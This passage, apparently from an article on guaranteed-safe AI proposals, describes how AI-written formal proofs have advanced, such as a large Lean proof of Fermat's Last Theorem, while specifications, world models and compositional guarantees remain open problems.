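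The parts of the proposal have advanced at very different speeds. Writing the proofs looked like a major obstacle in 2024. Since then, AI systems have written a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Xena's author needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to check. There has been no comparable success with specifications or world models, and no widely used general-purpose model comes with a guarantee of this kind. Where a full guarantee is out of reach, Marra and colleagues suggest weaker ones, for example guarantees that cover single components or apply only under stated conditions. They consider it an open problem to determine when guarantees about components imply a guarantee about the whole system.
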